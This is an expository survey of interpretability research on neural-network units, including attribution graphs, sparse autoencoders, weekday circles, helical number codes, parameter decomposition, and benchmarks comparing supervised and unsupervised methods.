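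Ameisen and colleagues also report more systematic tests. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the results one layer later were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with each further layer. The graphs are therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about long chains of steps.

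### An algorithm nobody proposed

Addition shows what a researcher can gain by starting without a hypothesis. Researchers who looked in open models for the carrying step taught in school found only faint signs of it. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36+59, Haiku computes the sum along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Another uses a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 to numbers ending in 9, which indicates that the answer ends in 5. Together, the paths give 95.

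When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit of 9+9 but keeps the correct tens digit. Inhibiting the features for the final 9 gave 91, but by the same logic the answer should have been 92, so the account is incomplete. Searches for a carry in this model could have failed repeatedly without suggesting any of this mechanism. The comparison with the carry tests is only suggestive, because those tests used other models.

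### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Much of the difficulty comes from freezing attention. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows information flowing from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that attention went there because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". A graph for the IOI task would likewise show "Mary" being copied but omit the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend.

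*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these explanations to attribution graphs.

A graph of active features also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, and an explanation of why Haiku answers a question must mention that suppression. The researchers found it by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. So they still needed a pair of contrasting prompts and some idea of what to contrast.

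The method spread quickly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for open-weight models, and researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other groups published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added a library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* traced graphs in Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images as well as text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) used the graphs to trace how the information a probe reads arises.

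*DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to image generators and finds that influence moves from the text stream to the image stream as the picture forms. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the models studied, edits to features chosen from the traced graph worked better than edits to features that merely tend to be active together. The graph-based edits still destroyed the object in a third of cases.

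Arora and colleagues' city-to-capital experiment replicated the Dallas example with neurons. This suggests that the intermediate step is real and that researchers can find it without training a transcoder with 30 million features.

### Better reconstruction and narrower features

If sparse features were the network's own units, a complete dictionary of them should reconstruct its activations. In Pythia, reconstruction errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. The largest transcoders left a normalised error of 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. The features can miss nearly everything on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

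Error nodes at least show where an explanation is incomplete, and larger dictionaries reduce the error. But larger dictionaries also produce narrower features, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the transcoder grew. Larger transcoders also had better reconstruction but were slightly less faithful to how the original model responds to interventions.

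In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. The general feature might then activate for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The same happens in the six-entry dictionary, where the "dogs" entry doesn't activate for dogs with numbers. Absorption can mislead causal experiments, because a researcher who removes the "US cities" feature and sees no change on a sentence about New York might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept there.

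Researchers recombine related features by hand, as with the "Texas" group. Ameisen and colleagues say this works but is laborious and probably loses information. It also brings back some of the human judgement that unsupervised discovery was meant to avoid, since someone has to decide which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the underlying problem is treating features as a flat list, because concepts exist at several levels of generality. Several groups have proposed "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which may help.

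### Is there one right dictionary?

The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reported this in 2025, and Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failure modes. The toy network suggests one way this can happen. If a dictionary has room for the three concepts and only one pair, and all pairs are equally common, no pair is a better choice than another, so the random starting weights determine which pair gets a feature.

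In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary could be a canonical set of units. Such a set would have to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members don't break down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace features the smaller one already had, but others improved its reconstruction when added, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

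To test atomicity, they trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Features in large dictionaries often turned out to be combinations of features from smaller ones. The toy network's "dogs and numbers" entry is one such combination, because its direction, (0.5, 0.87), is the sum of the directions for dogs and for numbers. Enlarging a dictionary therefore captures features that a smaller one misses, but it also adds features that aren't atomic.

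Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for canonical units by other means or choosing a sparse autoencoder's dictionary size to suit the task. Choosing the size by task is reasonable when the goal is to find units for studying or changing a particular behaviour, and a causal abstraction doesn't require its units to be unique. But it works poorly for listing everything a model represents, for instance to check that none of it is dangerous.

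*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores of how interpretable features are fail to separate trained transformers from randomly initialised ones. This is a serious objection to using sparse features as units, because a randomly initialised network has learned nothing. A likely reason for the result is that text itself has structure. Even random weights turn the word "she" into a distinctive vector, and an autoencoder can find that vector and get a good score for it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines more broadly whether the method beats random baselines.

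The natural defence of sparse features is that the evidence for them comes from interventions, not from readable labels. The gender experiment supports this defence only weakly, because the features that accounted for most of the effect were next to the word embeddings, where a random network might have them too. The Dallas experiment supports it much more strongly. The prompt never mentions Texas, so a Texas feature has to come from something the model learned, and replacing it with a California feature changed the answer to Sacramento.

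## Could the right unit be a curve, a magnitude or a piece of the weights?

Sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS) both rely on the assumption that a concept is a direction in a network's activations, or a small set of directions. One objection is that some concepts need several dimensions. Another, easily confused with the first, is that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, so that no subspace holds one concept without holding others. DAS can find a concept that needs several dimensions if the researcher allows enough of them, because the concept still lies in a subspace, but it can fail on a nonlinearly encoded concept whatever the size of the subspace.

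### A circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that don't split into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates form two groups that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, while different dog breeds would never be active together. A circle is irreducible because the value of each coordinate restricts the value of the other.

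They looked for such features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders, because an autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many overlapping features. They found circles in GPT-2 for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century.

On an ideal weekday circle, day d lies at (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)). If Monday is day 0, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, so a search for a single direction would miss part of the concept.

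Engels and colleagues tested the circle on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation at the weekday's token onto the circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

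They also found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found a similar but small shift in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did.

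Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day's changed the predicted time by at most about a minute. An equally large step in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than along it to a point between the two days.

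The unit for weekdays therefore seems to be a plane with seven meaningful regions, and the smooth ring is mostly a curve researchers have drawn through them. This may not hold for concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

### Six months after August

Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, model the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix times nine values:

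B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value gives a line and each T gives a circle, and together they form a generalised helix. The circle with T = 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with T = 2 encodes whether the number is even.

To test the helix in GPT-J, the researchers ran a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the one the helix predicts for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. The table compares this with copying in the real activation and with using two other nine-dimensional descriptions. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most.

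| Problem | Real activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix works well for addition and subtraction but misses something the model uses for the other two problems. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the original helix's success.

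Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds a and b by combining angles, as if turning the hands of a clock. Attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into the answer.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by numbering August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, and then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate its circle of months, although that would be a natural guess.

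DAS at the last token isolated the month and the offset with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer just after it. But a circular probe couldn't reliably find the answer's position on the month circle until layers 22 to 25.

They then swapped subspaces between tasks. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and such swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers these questions correctly. Patching from the month question into an addition problem made it output 14 or, oddly, 114. Swaps in this direction produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

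The second experiment distinguishes the two algorithms. Patching in the values from sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers in the addition problem. If the model rotated a circle of twelve months, both sums would end at March and leave the same value to patch. The model had therefore stored the sum before wrapping it around the year.

Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, perform most of this computation. Removing them lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 7 or 12.

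The weekday experiment by Engels and colleagues still shows that the circle carries the day into the computation, but their intervention couldn't identify the algorithm. Changing the input day should change the answer whether the model later rotates the circle or converts the day to a number. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may well use the circle differently.

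### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. Haiku has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

The researchers averaged Haiku's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe would not have revealed this shape, because a single direction predicts the count very well (R² of 0.985).

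Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a compromise, because a straight line would not separate the counts well enough and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a fixed offset, with the curve for the width of the line of text. The match is strongest when the line of text is nearly full.

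To test the curve, the researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count. Making this swap within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Deleting the subspace greatly changed Haiku's predictions only when the next token was a line break.

Sparse features divide this curve into ten overlapping pieces. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Ablating one piece would test a range of counts, not the count itself. Gurnee and colleagues consider the curve and the features both valid descriptions but call the large number of pieces a "complexity tax".

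The features were still useful for finding the curve. The researchers first tried probing and patching without the features and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. DAS would have had the same problem.

### When magnitude carries position

The circles, the helix and the counting curve all lie in linear subspaces. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that doesn't divide into subspaces. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single running state.

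The idea resembles storing the digits 3, 1 and 4 as the single number 3.14. Each digit's scale determines its place. Changing the second digit from 1 to 7 means adding 0.1 × (7 − 1), which gives 3.74. Swapping in another sequence's value would replace all three digits, because they share one direction.

The smallest networks do something similar with vectors. Each symbol has its own direction, and its position in the sequence determines its scale. The network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, removes it from the state and moves on to the next, so Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. To replace the symbol at position j, they change the state h to

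h′ = h + sⱼ(E_new − E_old)

where E_new and E_old are learned vectors for the two symbols and sⱼ is a learned scale for the position. (Each coordinate of the state has its own scale.) The table shows how often three kinds of intervention produced the intended sequence.

| Size of state | DAS, one subspace per position | DAS, one subspace per pair of neighbouring symbols | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
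| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

DAS itself doesn't seem to have caused the failures in the first row, since it succeeded on networks of similar size that didn't receive their own outputs as input. Limited space is a likely reason for the onion code. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 dimensions can keep separate, while the onion code needs only 30 directions.

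Both the linear and the onion interventions work in the largest networks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the learned scales can imitate how these networks store symbols in separate subspaces. A successful onion intervention is therefore good evidence for an onion code only when the best linear intervention fails on the same inputs.

It is unclear how much this matters for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025) that nobody knew of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is limited evidence that such variables are rare, because nearly all causal methods intervene on linear representations and would miss nonlinear ones. Searching with nonlinear maps risks false positives, because a flexible enough map can fit any algorithm to the network.

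An encoding can also look nonlinear because researchers chose the wrong variable. A small transformer trained on the board game Othello at first seemed to encode the board nonlinearly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it encodes each piece linearly as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

### Taking the weights apart

All of these units are patterns of activation. They show what information a network carries, but not which of its weights process it. Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and split it into components:

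θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component can include weights from any part of the network. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons and layers, one component could in principle contain all of it. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), has three loss terms:

- The components must add up to the original weights.
- For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps the top k, and requires a network built from only those to give the original output.
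- Each active component must be simple, meaning that it uses few independent directions and few layers.

The earlier two-neuron network shows what this should find. Its weight matrix has one column for each concept:

| | Dogs | Numbers | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

On an input about dogs, the network uses only the first column, so the natural components are three matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero. Standard matrix factorisation can't find them, because a matrix with two rows has at most two factors.

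APD recovered such columns from a network that stored five concepts in two neurons, although the components it found were about 10% too small. It also separated 100 functions that a network computed with only 50 neurons. The separation was less clean when those neurons were spread over two layers.

APD is expensive because each component is as large as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead write each weight matrix as a sum of small pieces:

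W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes to one direction, u_c. An auxiliary network predicts how important each piece is for the current input, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g_c = 1 stays intact, while one with g_c = 0 can take any strength from zero to full. The loss has four terms. The pieces must add up to the weights, the output must stay the same when all matrices have random strengths, it must also stay the same when only one matrix does, and the importance values must be small.

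The random strengths guard against pieces that cancel each other out. Removing two such pieces together would leave the output unchanged and make both look unimportant, but weakening only one of them reveals its effect.

This method recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tried, including a three-layer one. But on the network with 100 functions, it disagreed with APD, which had split the output matrix into 100 components. The newer method found 50 pieces that always act together and so form one large component. The three researchers attribute the difference to a poor choice of k in the earlier work. The choice of settings can evidently change what counts as a unit, even in a toy model.

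Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, still smaller than GPT-2 small. They added a penalty on pieces that the model needs for many inputs. As well as random strengths, they used a search for the strengths that do the most damage. The result has about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needs about 205 of them at each token position.

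Some of the attention pieces span several heads, so a search that tests one head at a time would split those pieces up. The researchers also used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

The decomposition is still rough. When each piece's strength was set to its predicted importance, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.99, the level the original model had reached after 9% of its training. After 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, the output's KL divergence from the original model's was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. At 160 steps the supposedly unimportant pieces clearly matter, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

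*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the cost by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data.

Removing a piece of the weights, like other ablations, doesn't show what the piece represents. An interchange intervention is less straightforward for weights, because they are the same for every input and have no source value to swap in. But the number a piece computes from the activation h, v_c · h, does depend on the input. A researcher could set that number to its value on a source input and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

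### Units that span several layers

If a network splits a computation between two MLPs, a search that scores each layer separately may find two weak effects and discard both. Cross-layer transcoders address this by letting one feature write to several layers. Gurnee and colleagues took their counting features from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary whose features can span several layers.

APD can also put weights from several layers into one component. In the later versions, each piece belongs to a single matrix, so researchers have to group the pieces afterwards to get a component that spans layers. In the toy models, the right groups are known. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method for grouping pieces but rarely used it, since most single pieces were already interpretable. The evidence for weight components that span layers therefore comes mainly from toy models.

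To test a unit of this kind, a researcher has to intervene on all its layers together and then on each layer separately. Gurnee and colleagues did the first of these when they changed the character count in three neighbouring layers at once. A large joint effect with weak separate effects does not prove that the layers form one unit, because backup heads produce the same pattern. Denoising can tell the two cases apart, since restoring a single layer should bring the behaviour back only if the layers are backups for each other.

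## Do supervised methods find better units than unsupervised ones?

Researchers can use a supervised method, such as a probe or distributed alignment search (DAS), to test a precise prediction about a concept, but they have to name the concept first. Unsupervised methods, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), can find units that researchers didn't expect, but nothing in the training ensures that the network uses those units. Several groups have compared the two approaches directly, and which one does better depends a lot on the task and on how researchers use their labels.

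### Black and white, or mine and theirs

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT that learned to produce legal Othello moves for the black and white players from lists of moves alone. The researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did this better than linear ones, so the model at first seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

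A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the problem was the labels. The model linearly represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Researchers could control its moves by adding vectors to this representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that this representation suits the task because the model plays both sides in turn, and the rules for a legal move depend only on which pieces belong to the player moving. With the mine/theirs labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three.

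A small calculation shows how the old labels could mislead. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| Player to move | t | m | Colour of the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | −1 | −1 | Black |

A piece is black when m × t = 1. No straight line in the plane of m and t separates the two colours, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, while a nonlinear probe can learn the product. The first result was correct about colour, but the model used a different variable. If the researchers had tested only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would always have matched, and they would have seen no sign of the error.

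Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found very similar board features in all of them, so the internal board isn't specific to one network. The Othello research is a good warning about hypotheses, but it isn't an example of unsupervised discovery, because researchers thought of better labels and then confirmed them with the same kind of probe.

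### Matching units to named variables

One track of the MIB benchmark compares methods for matching a named variable to part of an activation. Each method has to supply a location, a change of coordinates for the activation there, and a list of the new coordinates that should hold the variable. Mueller and colleagues then run interchange interventions on those coordinates and measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

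DAS uses the high-level model to learn its coordinates. Neurons (here, the coordinates of the residual stream), principal components and SAE features are defined before anyone proposes a high-level variable, so the researchers use the high-level model only to learn a mask that selects some of them. The simplest baseline swaps the full vector.

The hypothesis for multiple-choice questions is that a model first finds the position of the right answer in the list and then looks up the letter at that position. The table gives IIA in per cent for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

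| Unit swapped | Continent of a city | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 75 (85) | 77 (93) | 95 (97) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (71) | 63 (84) | 84 (99) |
| Selected principal components | 63 (70) | 52 (81) | 57 (96) |
| Selected SAE features | 64 (72) | 51 (65) | 73 (90) |
| Full vector | 48 (62) | 44 (77) | 61 (100) |

DAS has the best average in every column, and SAE features do no better than neurons. The full vector's scores vary the most, from a perfect score for the letter at its best layer to an average of 61. To see why, suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the answer is D. The source question labels its options Q, R, S and T, and the answer is R, the second option. The researcher swaps the full vector at the last token.

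| Layer | What the vector carries | Output | Variable that predicts this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Neither variable yet | D | None |
| Middle | The position, 2 | B | Position |
| Late | The letter, R | R | Letter |

Swapping the whole vector works perfectly in layers where the vector carries the right variable and nothing else that affects the answer. It fails in the other layers, including those where the vector carries both variables and only a smaller unit could separate them. A high score at the best layer therefore shows where a variable passes through, but not which part of the vector holds it. The average across layers can understate how well a method works, because it includes layers that the variable may never reach.

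Earlier work had shown that the four S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit together carry both the position of the repeated name and the name itself. In the same track, Mueller and colleagues tried every way of dividing whole heads between the two signals. The best division assigned the position to three heads and the name to the fourth. DAS subspaces within the heads predicted the logit difference more accurately, reducing the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. The heads therefore seem to specialise, though not completely.

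### Changing one fact about a city

The continent column comes from *RAVEL* (2024), in which Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced the benchmark, which tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Suppose a researcher replaces the value of the "continent" unit for Paris with its value for Tokyo. The model should complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still output "French" as the language spoken in Paris.

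In MIB's version, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute under test and half ask about another one. Half of the source prompts also ask about a different attribute, and the rest are Wikipedia sentences that only mention the city. A swap that changes everything about the city gets roughly the first half of the base prompts right, and a swap that changes nothing gets roughly the second half. The full vector's 48% is therefore about what a useless unit would score, and DAS's 75% is only halfway from there to 100%. DAS averaged just 57% on the city's country and 62% on its language. Supervision helps, but it doesn't cleanly separate facts that usually go together.

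In the original study, on Llama 2 7B, DAS also performed best among five families of methods, once the researchers trained it both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the others.

Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger ran a related test on GPT-2 small in 2024. They took four publicly available SAEs and learned a mask over each one's features to try to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. The SAEs struggled to match plain neurons, and none came close to DAS. One possible reason is that an SAE may have a single feature for a well-known city, which would carry its country, continent and language together.

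### The carry that no method found

Every method did badly on the carry in two-digit addition. In Gemma-2, the methods averaged between 29% and 33%, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, DAS averaged 54% and reached 65% at its best layer, while selected SAE features averaged 38%. A two-digit number is one token in Llama but two in Gemma, which probably explains the difference between the models.

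Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a nonlinear form, such as the onion code found in small recurrent networks. Later evidence from the same Llama model fits the first explanation better, because the periodic neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in it may not need a separate carry to add two numbers. The IIA scores could not have revealed this, since they show only that the hypothesis fits poorly.

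### Is the contest fair?

DAS has an advantage in this benchmark because it optimizes nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues accept this and use DAS as a ceiling for judging unsupervised features.

The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more informative, because the same kind of mask selects both. If the features were closer to the network's own units, the mask should have found a better set among them, but it didn't. I would not rely much on the multiple-choice results alone, since that task has only about 100 training examples and a large dictionary contains many wrong features that the mask could select. But the city data has 100,000 training examples, according to Arad and colleagues, and the features still did no better than neurons there.

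A deeper limitation is that people specified all the benchmark's variables in advance, so a method gets no credit for finding others. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 to numbers ending in 9. That feature would score poorly if tested as the carry variable, even if the model relied on it for every such sum.

### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a more practical use of units on 500 concepts. Its concepts came from the automatic labels of existing SAE features for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, so each concept already had a feature that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept, written by a language model.

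The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. For steering, the researchers pushed the model towards the concept while it answered an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave the answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero.

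| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction used both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it.

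Asking the model to mention the concept worked best, and SAEs came well behind the best supervised methods. But supervision alone doesn't explain these results. The linear probe learned from the same labels as the other supervised methods and detected concepts almost perfectly, yet it steered worse than an SAE feature that had used no labels. Using labels to pick a better SAE feature closed most of the gap in detection but didn't improve steering. ReFT-r1 steered well because its training included steering. The same difference between reading information and changing it separates probes from DAS.

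Detection was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, higher than the SAE features with automatic labels. Wu and colleagues attribute the features' lower score partly to those labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

Later work narrows the steering gap by choosing features differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the words whose logits the feature directly raises. The input score measures how well those words match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on the model's output. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were fairly ineffective even when they looked relevant to the concept. This may be why choosing the feature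 that best detects a concept hadn't helped in AxBench.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with users' tags, such as "baseball", on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums. They ran Gemma-2-9B on the posts and matched SAE features to the tags, counting a feature as active on a post if it fired on a large enough share of the tokens. After filtering out rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. Dropping the output-score filter made little difference, which surprised them because the remaining steps only measure correlation.

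This is good evidence that the automatic labels had made SAEs look worse than they are. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested the concepts that their features matched best, so it isn't a full reversal. If someone needs to steer towards a concept chosen in advance, the dictionary may have no good feature for it.

### Spotting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried SAEs on another practical task, detecting harmful user requests. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B for this task. Some of the 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the probes had never seen.

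An ordinary linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect on both the familiar and the new prompts. The team had expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to do well on the new prompts, since it would have less room to learn accidental patterns, but a single feature couldn't even fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation also fell short, so the SAE was losing relevant information.

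Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar result on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression on the original activations, including when labels were scarce, noisy or unbalanced. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve performance. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe being repeatedly fooled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

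Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority because of a run of disappointing results, both their own and other researchers'. They didn't call SAEs useless.

Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the SHIFT experiment on gender cues, objected that the probing test doesn't measure what people thought it did. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not yield probes that transfer better, because a rule built from a few clear concepts needn't be more robust than one built from many. He preferred to test whether people can use their understanding of the features to exclude some of them, as in SHIFT. Excluding features could remove an unwanted cue when no labelled data isolates it, which ordinary probes can't do. The DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been fine, but one this large suggests SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

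Another commenter in the same discussion raised what seems to me a better objection, that the model may have its own concept which matches the researchers' idea of harmful intent 98% of the time. A probe trained on the researchers' labels will learn the researchers' concept, while an SAE might find the model's and score worse on the benchmark for that reason. This is the same problem as in Othello, with "harmful" in place of "black". The commenter proposed predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. However, the probing experiments give no evidence that the SAE did find the model's concept.

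### Looking for things nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results come from detection and steering, tasks in which the researcher supplies the concept as an input. They claim that SAEs do better when the concept is the output.

In one example, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model name each one. Each name became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain theme attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

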